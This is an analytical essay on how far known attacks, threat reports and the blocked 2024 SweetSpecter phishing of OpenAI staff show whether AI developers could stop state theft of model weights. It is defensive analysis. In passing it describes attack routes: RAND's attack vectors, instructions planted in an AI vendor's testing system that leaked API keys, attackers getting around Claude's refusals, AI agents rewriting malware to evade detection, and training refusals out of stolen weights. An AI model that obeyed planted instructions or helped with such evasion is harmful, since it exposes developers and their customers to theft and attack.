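# What known attacks and thefts reveal about AI developers' security against states

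## What is being protected, from whom, and what can outsiders see?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They sell access to their models over the internet but keep the models themselves on servers they control. Foreign governments have reasons to want copies, and a few of them run the world's most capable hacking operations. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a developer could stop such an operation, because they cannot test the developer's security. Investors, legislators and researchers must rely mostly on attacks that companies announce, break-ins that come to light, court cases involving employees, and the fact that no state is known to have stolen a leading model.

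### The weights

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them using an enormous amount of text until the model gives good answers. The finished numbers, called the model weights, hold the model's abilities, so anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer.

The standard work on guarding that file is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. Its case for putting weights first is largely that a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. On the estimate it used, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are fragments of words; four of them make about three words). At that rate,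 the reported cost of training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. The thief would also need computers and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but RAND thought that the weights themselves might reveal the architecture.

A developer can watch how customers use its model and cut them off, but it can't do this with a stolen copy. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that misuse of openly published weights is harder to monitor because people can run them on their own machines. The same is true of stolen weights. The model's trained-in refusals are not much of an obstacle either. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a thief could train them away and then use the model for weapons development or mass surveillance.

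Banerjee also explains what a thief would not gain. Selling public access to the stolen model would probably not pay, since the developer can serve it more cheaply. The weights reveal the architecture but little about how the developer produced them. And if openly published models trail the best ones by only a few months, a stolen copy of a model already on sale is worth less than it sounds. The most valuable targets are therefore unreleased models, especially any that speed up AI research. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, reaches the same conclusion about China, which could use such a model in military and cyber operations or train smaller, cheaper models on its outputs. Both sources argue from what a state would gain, not from evidence of what any state has decided to do.

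### The other secrets

News about stolen AI secrets may concern training methods rather than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 study, explains the difference. Stolen weights are a working model that the thief can use immediately, while a stolen training method can help build each new generation of models, but only for someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

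Weights and methods are also stolen or leaked in different ways. Weights take up terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, so a developer has some chance of noticing someone copying them out. Methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some are brief enough to be overheard in a phone call. An engineer's theft of design documents therefore shows that documents can be stolen, which is much easier than stealing weights.

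Some developers also hold chip designs, which are useful only to a thief who can get chips made. Leaked customer data can seriously harm the customers, but it contains no part of the model.

A successful distillation campaign is poor evidence about how well a developer guards its model's weights. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so the imitator needs only the answers the model gives out, not the file containing its weights. RAND still counts distillation among the ways of attacking weights, since a good imitation serves some of the same purposes as the stolen weights would. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI that China-based AI companies are distilling American frontier models.

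### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND counted 38 attack vectors, or distinct techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for instance through a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about (a "zero-day")
- compromising existing credentials, by deception or by guessing passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
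- bypassing the main security system altogether, for instance by finding a second, less secure copy
- AI-specific attacks, such as planting malicious code in machine-learning software
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and the signals that hardware gives off
- unauthorised physical access, which runs from a planted device up to armed break-in and military takeover
- supply-chain attacks, which reach the target through a supplier or a piece of software that it uses
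- human intelligence: bribes, extortion, placing a candidate in a job

Most entries rest on documented use against real systems. RAND also included techniques that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. Many of the routes are independent of one another, so strong defenses against some do not make up for weak defenses against others. For example, perfect software security does not protect against an employee who takes a bribe.

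### From amateurs to top-priority state operations

RAND ranked attackers in five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. The tiers describe operations rather than countries, so the same state can run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another.

| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical cases | Matching defence |
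|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority efforts by capable groups | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops them |
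| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with state resources behind them | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

RAND describes SL5, in the last row, more cautiously than the other levels. It says only that protection at that level could plausibly be claimed, and in 2024 it judged the level impossible to reach for the time being.

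The OC3 tier includes both ransomware gangs and resentful researchers because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap. A developer could therefore have a good record against gangs and still be vulnerable to its own staff.

### Why resisting criminals is a different claim from resisting a state

"Our security stops criminals" and "our security stops a top state operation" sound like the same claim at two strengths. Some of the difference is indeed one of degree: between OC3 and OC5 the budget grows a thousandfold. In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) gave one example of how the odds change. An amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, where the most capable state would have more than 80 per cent. (The experts behind such estimates had in mind an average technology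 company with basic defences, so these are not forecasts for OpenAI or Google.)

But the difference is partly one of kind, because eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and open to OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals doesn't need to guard against those eight, and defeating criminals doesn't test its defenses against them. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four, and SL5 eight. In the Financial Times report behind Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two unnamed people placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. At critical points, SL4 also requires protections built into hardware instead of relying on software. SL5 also requires keeping the weights, except those in use for customers, on a network with no outside connection, which conflicts with selling access online. In the summary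 of the same study, RAND (2024) said it was infeasible at the time to protect models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install.

States can also try again, and each further attempt takes few extra resources because they can reuse the tools and access they have already built. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a defence stops nine in ten such operations, which would fit the definition of SL4, and a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

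All of this is expert judgement from interviews with 32 people, who disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. It seems right to treat the lower levels as fairly well understood and the upper two as informed guesses.

### What reaches the public

Outsiders have seven kinds of evidence to work with.

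- Threat reports, in which a company describes hostile activity that it saw and acted on. Whatever it missed cannot be in them.
- Blocked attacks. These establish that someone tried and that a defence held against that attempt.
- Breaches that came to light. Each proves that some route was open, though often not a route to the weights.
- Prosecutions of insiders. A charge is an allegation until the accused pleads guilty or a court convicts.
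- Silence, meaning that no theft of a leading model's weights by a state has become public.
- Comparison with other firms, chiefly large technology companies that states have broken into.
- Direct statements by developers, their staff and outside reviewers, who know more than anyone else and may have reasons to shade what they tell.

A single news story can contain several of these. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, reports a criminal charge against an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device, complaints about lax controls from unnamed people, and a spokesperson's reply that the company invests heavily in security. The charge is unproven, concerns one man, and is not about weights. The complaints and the reply can both be true, since a company can spend a lot on security and still have lax controls.

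The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such items support a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by ten. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless because it leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a burglar alarm has never rung, nobody knows whether burglars came, and the claim to be tested is that the locks are good. For simplicity, assume that good locks keep every burglar out, bad locks keep nobody out, and the alarm rings only for someone inside. Silence is then certain if the locks are good. If they are bad, the alarm stays silent only if no burglar came or it missed one who did. The probability of this is 1 − qd, where q is the chance that a burglar came and d is the chance that the alarm detects one. The likelihood ratio in favour of good locks is therefore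 1/(1 − qd).

If a burglar certainly came and the alarm catches nine in ten, the ratio is 10, and the silence is good evidence that the locks work. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that a burglar came, the ratio falls to about 1.1. If a burglar certainly came but was a professional who disables such alarms nineteen times in twenty, it falls to about 1.05. We can't tell these cases apart from the silence alone, so applying this to stolen weights requires estimates of q and d for state operations, and neither is easy to estimate.

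The central difficulty in this subject is that the attacks that matter most are designed to leave no public trace. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The thief also has strong reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee notes that exposure would damage the thief's diplomatic relations and lead developers to tighten their security, and that a developer could recognise its own model in public use, for instance by planting a secret passphrase that triggers a telltale response. A state that wants to keep using a stolen model will therefore run it in private.

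RAND reports that many of the national security experts it spoke to said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that, and people in such jobs may be inclined to stress the threat. RAND also claims that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, but the support for this is weak because the work it cites studied undiscovered software flaws, not intrusions. Clumsy attacks still become public more often than skilled ones, and this selection effect hardly depends on either claim. As a result, the public record is fullest for attackers in the lower tiers and thinnest for the top tier, OC5. We would expect a long list of defeated attacks both from a developer that can stop everybody and from one that can stop everybody except the few states with the most to gain.

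## What do AI developers' threat reports say about attacks on the developers themselves?

AI developers' threat reports contain very little about attacks on the developers themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish them to show how people misuse ChatGPT and Claude. An attack on the company itself appears only if it involved such misuse or if the company chose to add it anyway. The small number of attacks in the reports therefore reflects what the companies chose to write about at least as much as what happened to them.

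### Who writes the reports, and from what evidence

The fullest recent threat report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company's Threat Intelligence team, which Jacob Klein heads according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, produced it. OpenAI involves more teams in this work. Its *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) lists intelligence, investigations, security, safety and policy teams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began doing so in February 2024. Google also has a threat tracker, and Anthropic mentions a 2026 edition about hostile distillation.

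Most of the evidence in these reports is what the offenders typed into the developer's own service. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators use scammers' messages to ChatGPT to estimate how much money a Cambodian romance scam made, but say they cannot verify the figures. Memos that operators had ChatGPT write for their superiors exposed a Russian influence operation, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), by the Arizona radio station KJZZ. Some of those memos claimed credit for events in which the operators had no part. Anthropic says that it cannot follow an influence operation's material once it leaves Claude, so it then relies on public sources and data from other platforms.

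A case usually starts with an alert or a tip. In May 2026 an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Another case, about fake grassroots posts in Kenya, began with a tip from OpenAI. Investigators then try to identify who is behind the accounts. They ban the accounts and share what they have learned with authorities and other companies. Anthropic publishes only some cases, which it says it picked as the most notable and novel and which aren't typical misuse.

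### Attacks with a model and attacks on its developer

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets. The group needed accounts and a way around Claude's refusals, but it did not need to enter Anthropic's network, and we can't tell from this episode whether it could have.

In 2026, Anthropic described the campaign a little more cautiously, as "suspected state-sponsored". It added that the group's method, in which the model carries out much of the attack by itself, had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The case shows that Anthropic's account monitoring can catch a capable group, though here it did so only after the group had begun attacking others. But a company that is good at monitoring accounts for misuse could still be poor at protecting its model weights.

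Thefts from customers are easy to confuse with attacks on the developer. Many involve API keys, the strings of characters that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal data theft and extortion collective, stole such keys from several victims and ran further attacks on one of them for about three weeks. Anthropic says that all the keys came from customers' systems. A stolen key lets the thief get answers from the model, as a paying customer can, but brings the thief no closer to the weights.

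### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic released the report on 10 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, calls it the company's most detailed account of misuse. The report covers activity in seven harm areas that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic gives no total, but the report describes 44 cases if each operation and each company accused of distillation counts as one.

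| Harm area | Cases | Aimed at Anthropic | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 6 | 1 | Break-ins at AI vendors, in search of access to an unreleased Claude model |
| Influence operations | 9 | 0 | – |
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 | – |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | – |
| Biological misuse | 5 | 0 | – |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | 0 | – |
| Distillation | 7 | 7 | Fraudulent accounts, proxy services and bought transcripts |
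| Total | 44 | 8 | |

The total depends somewhat on how cases are counted. For example, one Russian case covers four accounts, and one Iranian case covers three institutions. Seven of the eight cases aimed at Anthropic are distillation campaigns, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies, not the Chinese government.

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 broke into hotel-booking and financial platforms before turning to the AI industry. The attacker planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated testing, and the system revealed its credentials, including production keys for several developers' models. In a follow-on campaign, the attacker tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen ways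 to reach that model and that all of them failed.

Banerjee and The Cipher Brief argued that unreleased models would be the most valuable targets. This criminal wanted to use one, which is quite different from wanting to copy its weights. The attacker targeted outside companies that might have had early access, a supply-chain attack of the kind on RAND's list. The attacker also used Claude, first with their own keys and later with stolen ones. Anthropic would have seen much less of a similar attack carried out with another company's model.

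None of the 44 cases involves phishing of Anthropic's staff, a bribed or planted employee, an intrusion into Anthropic's network, or an attempt to copy weights. Anthropic says that neither GTG-50020 nor the ShinyHunters affiliates compromised its own systems, but this covers only those criminals and is not a general assurance.

### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 describes two cases, neither of them an attack on OpenAI. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian operation ran a sham research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with real outlets. OpenAI did not identify who ultimately ran either operation.

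Two cases are too few to say much, so this count includes OpenAI's earlier disclosures from the same year. The February report describes seven cases: two scams, an apparent social engineering attempt by accounts probably in China, and four influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds two groups of accounts. In August, OpenAI disclosed a scam campaign, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* places in the Cambodian town of Poipet, and the Russian campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In all 13 cases, including the October pair, people used ChatGPT to deceive or manipulate somebody else.

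The closest thing to an attack on OpenAI in the June report targeted the company's reputation. OpenAI includes a screenshot of a post about "ChatGPT data theft" from an X account linked to one of the operations. This matters to outsiders who collect reports of stolen AI data, because people running an influence campaign can spread such a claim whether or not anyone stole anything.

OpenAI's October 2024 report describes phishing emails sent to OpenAI's own staff, so the company's reports can include attacks on itself. None of Anthropic's seven harm areas obviously covers such a case.

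### How attacks drop out of the record

The public learns of an attack on a developer only if someone notices it, attributes it, and judges it both safe and useful to publish. Some attacks drop out at each step, and those by the most capable attackers are the most likely to drop out early.

Developers probably never noticed most of the attacks missing from these reports. Teams that monitor accounts are best at catching people who use the company's model and talk freely to it. Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. In OpenAI's February report, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI was able to conclude that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user came back for help editing status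 reports.

These threat reports don't cover more disciplined operators or most ways of stealing the weights. An agent who bribes an engineer or taps a cable doesn't need a Claude account. The developer's network-security staff might still notice such an attack, but outsiders will hear of it only if the company decides to tell them.

Developers do not always leave out attacks they cannot attribute. OpenAI published the Iranian case although it could establish only that the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire. More often, a report omits the state's name, so a state operation run through a contractor or with criminals' tools looks like ordinary crime. Anthropic thinks attribution is getting harder because AI lets lone operators do what used to require a state's resources, which makes skill a weaker clue to who is behind an attack. Anthropic's confidence in its own attributions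 varies considerably. For example, it had only low confidence in its assessment that a contractor for Chinese state security had run one operation against Uyghurs in Syria.

Publishing an account of an attack could do harm by showing the attacker what the defender knows. The companies have reason not to report attacks that they are still watching, that exploit a weakness they have not yet fixed, or that they learned of from an intelligence agency. Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and most of the biological details from its biology cases, and shared some evidence about a network of fraudulent dating apps only with Apple and Google. A serious attempt to steal model weights would give a company stronger reasons to stay silent than either of these examples.

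Finally, developers report only the attacks they think are worth publishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives its purpose as helping industry and society identify and avoid threats. Routine attacks, such as the password guessing that any large company faces every day, teach readers nothing, so developers leave them out. They probably also leave out attacks that would embarrass them without helping anyone else. The distillation cases, by contrast, were attractive for Anthropic to publish because they concern its competitors, though that doesn't make them false.

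Anthropic does publish some embarrassing failures. It admits that Claude produced surveillance briefings for a Chinese security bureau over many sessions without refusing, and that the operator of the covert science platform returned within days of the ban. But these are failures to prevent misuse, and a company might be less open about a break-in.

The percentages below are invented to illustrate how the four steps combine. Each is the chance that an attack on a developer gets through one of the steps, given that it got through the earlier ones.

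| Step | Criminal attack | Top state operation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices it | 90% | 20% |
| Investigators attribute it well enough to write it up | 50% | 50% |
| The company judges it safe to publish | 90% | 50% |
| The company judges it useful to publish | 50% | 50% |
| All four | about 20% | 2.5% |

If ten criminal attacks took place, the chance that none became public would be 0.7975^10, or about 10 per cent, so an empty public record would be fairly good evidence against ten such attacks. For ten state operations, the chance would be 0.975^10, or about 78 per cent. The likelihood ratio favouring no state operations over ten is then 1/0.78, or roughly 1.3, so an empty record would hardly change the odds.

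The calculation treats the ten attacks as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same few people decide what to publish each time. If a company's policy is never to discuss attacks on itself, its reports will include none, however many there were, and the ratio is exactly 1.

### What the reports do establish

The reports are much better evidence about attackers than about the developers' defences. They confirm that state-linked hackers are active and that some use the developers' own products. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose methods and targets match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

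The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email records from at least eight. It tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, which gives that part of Anthropic's account some outside support. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if they did, rewrote the malware until the products no longer caught it. Anthropic names no AI developer among the targets, but hackers who can do this to ministries and arms makers could presumably try it on a technology company.

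Attackers with far fewer resources also did well. Anthropic says that Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, used Claude to search network appliances for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. One French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. If one person with a good model can do the work of several, an OC3 operation no longer needs the ten professionals RAND describes, and developers should expect more such operations.

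That inference calls for caution, both because Anthropic sells the tool whose power it is describing and because it reports that none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique: the attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, only faster and more cheaply. The evidence therefore concerns the middle of RAND's scale and is of little use for judging OC5.

The reports also show companies and governments exchanging intelligence. Besides the tip about Kenya, Anthropic told other affected AI developers about the covert science platform. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI gave the authorities information on both October operations. Developers may therefore receive warnings that outsiders never see, which should make them somewhat harder to attack than their public record suggests. Such warnings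 help most against groups that reuse servers and methods across victims, and least against an operation that a state has built for a single target, because no earlier victim exists to pass on a warning.

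## What did the blocked phishing of OpenAI's staff show?

In May 2024, an outside security team warned OpenAI that someone was emailing malware to its staff. OpenAI disclosed the attempt on 9 October (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). It attributed the emails to a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter and said they had failed. As far as OpenAI knew, nobody had publicly identified a US AI company as one of the group's targets before.

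### The emails

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the attackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Their emails carried an attachment called "some problems.zip", which contained a Windows shortcut file. Opening the shortcut would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages and, in the background, decrypted and started SugarGh0st, a remote-access trojan (malware that lets someone else operate the computer). Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attack exploited a software flaw. It depended on an employee opening a stranger's file, and a company that sells to the public has to handle requests for help from strangers.

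Proofpoint, an email security company, had already described these emails in its *Security Brief* of 16 May, after first seeing the files on 8 May. The sender used a free email account and wrote to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) noted that Proofpoint did not name the organisation. This is almost certainly the same campaign, because the attachment has the same name in both companies' reports and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for the picture of the email. The public therefore heard about the attack within about a week but learned whose staff it targeted only five months later.

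The sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought the likely aim was non-public information about generative AI. That could include model weights, but an engineer's laptop is a much better source of training methods than of weights. Proofpoint also noted that Reuters had reported on 8 May that the US government wanted to limit Chinese access to generative AI. But that report can't have prompted the campaign, because Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat research team, later found that the group had already created the internet domain for controlling the malware in March.

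SugarGh0st would have given the attackers a lot of control over an infected computer. Cisco Talos, which first analysed the malware in November 2023, found that it could record keystrokes, take screenshots, use the webcam, search and copy files, run any command and delete logs that could help an investigator. The version in the May emails accepted fewer commands, but Proofpoint did not say which were missing.

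An attacker with this much control of an engineer's work laptop could read what the engineer read and collect passwords as the engineer typed them. To steal the weights, the attacker would still have needed an account with permission to read them, a way around any limits on copying, and a way to move terabytes without anyone noticing. When RAND asked experts how likely various attacks were to succeed, it did not count control of a company device with no useful permissions as a success.

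### What OpenAI knew and when

The tip came from what OpenAI calls a "credible source", whose security team had seen the emails going to corporate and personal accounts. OpenAI's security team then contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that "existing security controls" had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. Investigators studying the servers behind the campaign also found ChatGPT accounts that used them, and OpenAI banned those accounts. OpenAI gives the month of the tip but no other dates.

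A credible source also told OpenAI that the ChatGPT accounts probably belonged to SweetSpecter. This may or may not be the same source. The Washington Times (2024) noted that OpenAI did not identify who sent the tip. Proofpoint is the obvious candidate. Another is Yahoo's security team, which Proofpoint thanked for its help, but both are guesses.

If the controls already existed, the block did not depend on the tip, which is a point in OpenAI's favour. But OpenAI does not claim that anyone there had noticed the campaign before the tip arrived. A mail filter can discard a spy's message as spam without anyone knowing who sent it. So the filter seems to have worked, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have recognised the attack without the tip.

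OpenAI also doesn't say which security control blocked the emails. It could have been a scanner that recognised the SugarGh0st malware, a check on the sender's reputation, or a rule against shortcut files inside zip archives. The difference matters for later attacks because such a scanner may miss new malware, while a ban on shortcut files would stop any attack that used them.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the employees' personal accounts. OpenAI's specific finding covers only corporate email, but the summary of *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the OpenAI report that contained the case, calls the phishing of both personal and corporate addresses unsuccessful. It states that the company's security mechanisms blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes". A company does not normally filter its employees' private email, however, so something else must have protected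 those accounts. Perhaps the email provider caught the messages, the employees ignored them, or someone opened the file on a Mac, where Windows malware does not run.

OpenAI may well know which of these happened, since its staff could have looked in their inboxes. It has not said what it checked, or whether anyone examined the employees' own computers. An infected home computer could matter a great deal if its owner used it to sign in to work. The outside team could also have missed some recipients, whom OpenAI would then have had no reason to contact. It seems reasonable to believe that the attack failed, though the evidence for this seems weaker for the private accounts than for the corporate ones.

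### How capable was the attacker?

Judging by its tools, the operation belongs in OC2, RAND's tier for a single capable professional.

SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0st RAT, whose source code has been public since 2008. The shortcut file was nearly identical to ones that Talos had published six months before, down to the false timestamps. Proofpoint judged that neither the malware nor its delivery was technically sophisticated, and that almost all the email addresses in the SugarGh0st campaigns it had seen appeared to be publicly available. Someone still had to pick the targets, write a plausible email and rent a server, but one person could do all of that.

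The users of the ChatGPT accounts asked how people build internet-wide scanners, how to find systems with a well-known flaw called Log4Shell, and which attachment names would avoid being blocked. We wouldn't expect an OC5 operation to ask these questions either, although junior staff in a large organisation might ask them.

The operation could be rated OC3. Somebody maintained SugarGh0st as a private variant and used it against targets in several countries from August 2023 onwards, which looks like the work of a team over many months. The narrow choice of targets also suggests that the attackers cared about the result. But most of this evidence concerns the group's other work, and little of that effort went into the emails to OpenAI. Even if we count the cost of developing the malware, no public evidence puts the operation above OC3.

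The evidence that a state was behind the phishing is also weaker than the headlines suggest. In 2023, Cisco Talos had low confidence that the malware's operators spoke Chinese, which it raised to medium in a later profile of the group, which it calls SneakyChef. Proofpoint had nothing to strengthen the attribution, and OpenAI wrote only of a "suspected China-based adversary". None of the three stated any level of confidence that the group worked for the Chinese government, which denies such accusations in general.

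A firmer attribution exists, but it may concern a different group. For SweetSpecter's earlier history, OpenAI links to *Operation Diplomatic Specter*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 had high confidence that a single attacker, acting for Chinese state-aligned interests, had spied on at least seven government bodies. But Unit 42 used the name "SweetSpecter" for a piece of malware that it found similar to SugarGh0st, not for the group. It has since named the group Phantom Taurus, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New China-Aligned Hackers Hit State and Telecom Sectors*. OpenAI seems to treat SweetSpecter and this group as the same, without explaining why.

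### A first attempt and a best attempt

If the group that phished OpenAI's staff is the same one Unit 42 observed, it used much less against OpenAI than it had available. Unit 42 watched the group it was tracking break into mail servers, search them for chosen keywords and copy whole mailboxes. That group used malware that nobody had publicly described before, including one program customised for a single victim. When defenders interrupted its work, it adapted and tried to get back in.

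Even a capable group has good reason to start with simple tools, because every use of a valuable one risks exposing it, and that risk is unnecessary if a zip file will get the attacker in. Proofpoint concluded from this campaign that even highly targeted operations may rely on commodity tools to get in. A weak group would have sent much the same email because it had nothing better. We therefore can't tell from a simple attempt whether the attackers had better tools.

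The group behind the phishing attempt probably lacked the access it wanted in May 2024, since people who already had a hidden foothold in OpenAI's network would have had less need to write to fewer than ten employees and hope that one opened a file. But we can't conclude the same about a whole state, because intelligence agencies keep secrets from each other, and a service with access to OpenAI would have little reason to tell a group that was sending out recycled malware.

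### How much is one blocked attack worth?

Suppose the filter at a developer with strong security stops this kind of email 99 per cent of the time, and an ordinary firm's filter stops it 95 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they seem fair for malware that researchers had publicly described months earlier. The likelihood ratio in favour of strong security is then 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who thought OpenAI's security was equally likely to be strong or ordinary before the news should raise the probability that it is strong from 50 to about 51 per cent.

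More blocked campaigns would strengthen the evidence only slowly. Ten independent ones would give a ratio of about 1.5, and it would take 56 to reach a ratio of 10. Several copies of one email hardly count as separate tests, since a filter that stops one will probably stop the others.

A phishing email that gets through is much more informative than one that is blocked. Under the same assumptions, such an email gets past the strong developer's filter 1 per cent of the time and past the ordinary firm's 5 per cent of the time. One that got through would therefore multiply the odds that the target is an ordinary firm by five, and it would take about 39 independent blocks to cancel it out. It therefore matters which attacks get published, because a record of only blocked attacks leaves out the most informative cases.

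Even a ratio of 1.04 is too high if the question is whether a developer could resist a state. A developer at SL3 should be about as good at stopping a recycled trojan as one at SL5, and if both would stop it 99 per cent of the time, the ratio is exactly 1.

OpenAI's performance could also be judged more favorably, because the company did more than filter email. The filter stopped the attack before any employee had to make a good decision, as a defender would want. OpenAI then contacted its staff, traced the attackers' servers to accounts on its own service, banned them and published the case. It was under no obvious pressure to publish, since Proofpoint had not named OpenAI. Axios noted that OpenAI had advertised for an insider-risk investigator the week before Proofpoint's report, so the company was apparently also thinking about threats that no email filter can stop.

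OpenAI's investigation and publication of the attack are probably better evidence of strong security than the block. If 80 per cent of strong developers and 40 per cent of ordinary firms would have responded this way (these figures are also invented), the likelihood ratio is 2. Together with the block, this would raise someone's estimate of the chance that OpenAI is a strong developer from 50 per cent to about 68 per cent.

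The follow-up is evidence that OpenAI had a working security team with useful contacts in the industry. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could stop a top state operation, because a developer able to stop only criminals would also have answered the tip. The attack was stopped at the first layer of defense, so it didn't test later layers, such as the controls on an engineer's laptop or on the servers that hold the weights.

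### What would make a disclosure informative?

An account of a blocked attack is strong evidence of good security only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a less secure developer. OpenAI left out most of the details outsiders need to judge that.

| Detail | In the SweetSpecter case | What would be strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Depth reached | Stopped before corporate inboxes; no explanation for personal accounts | The attacker got past some layers and a later one held |
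| Time to detection | Only the month of the tip | Dates of entry and discovery, hours or days apart |
| Who detected it | An unnamed outside team raised the alarm | The developer's own monitoring, without a tip |
| Attacker's resources | Recycled malware and a free email account | Signs of OC4 or above, such as an unknown software flaw or a tool built for this target |
| Control that worked | "Existing security controls" | Enough detail to tell a standard product from a defence that few companies have |
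| Other attempts | No figures | How many serious attempts the developer saw in a year, and how many got past each layer |
| Outside confirmation | An email security company confirmed the emails but not the block | An independent investigator who examined the logs |

The attacker's resources and how far the attack got matter most, because they determine which defences the attack tested. Detection time matters because an intruder needs time to find and copy the weights. The number of other attempts is probably the hardest detail to get from a company, but without it nobody can tell whether blocking the attack it publicised was typical or an unusual success.

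Suppose a developer announced that a state-linked group had used a previously unknown flaw to take over an engineer's laptop, that the developer's staff noticed within four hours, and that outside investigators confirmed from the logs that the intruder never reached the weights. If a developer able to resist such groups would manage this 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary firm 10 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 6. This would be much stronger evidence of good security than the blocked SweetSpecter phishing, though the headlines would be worse because the company would be admitting to a break-in.

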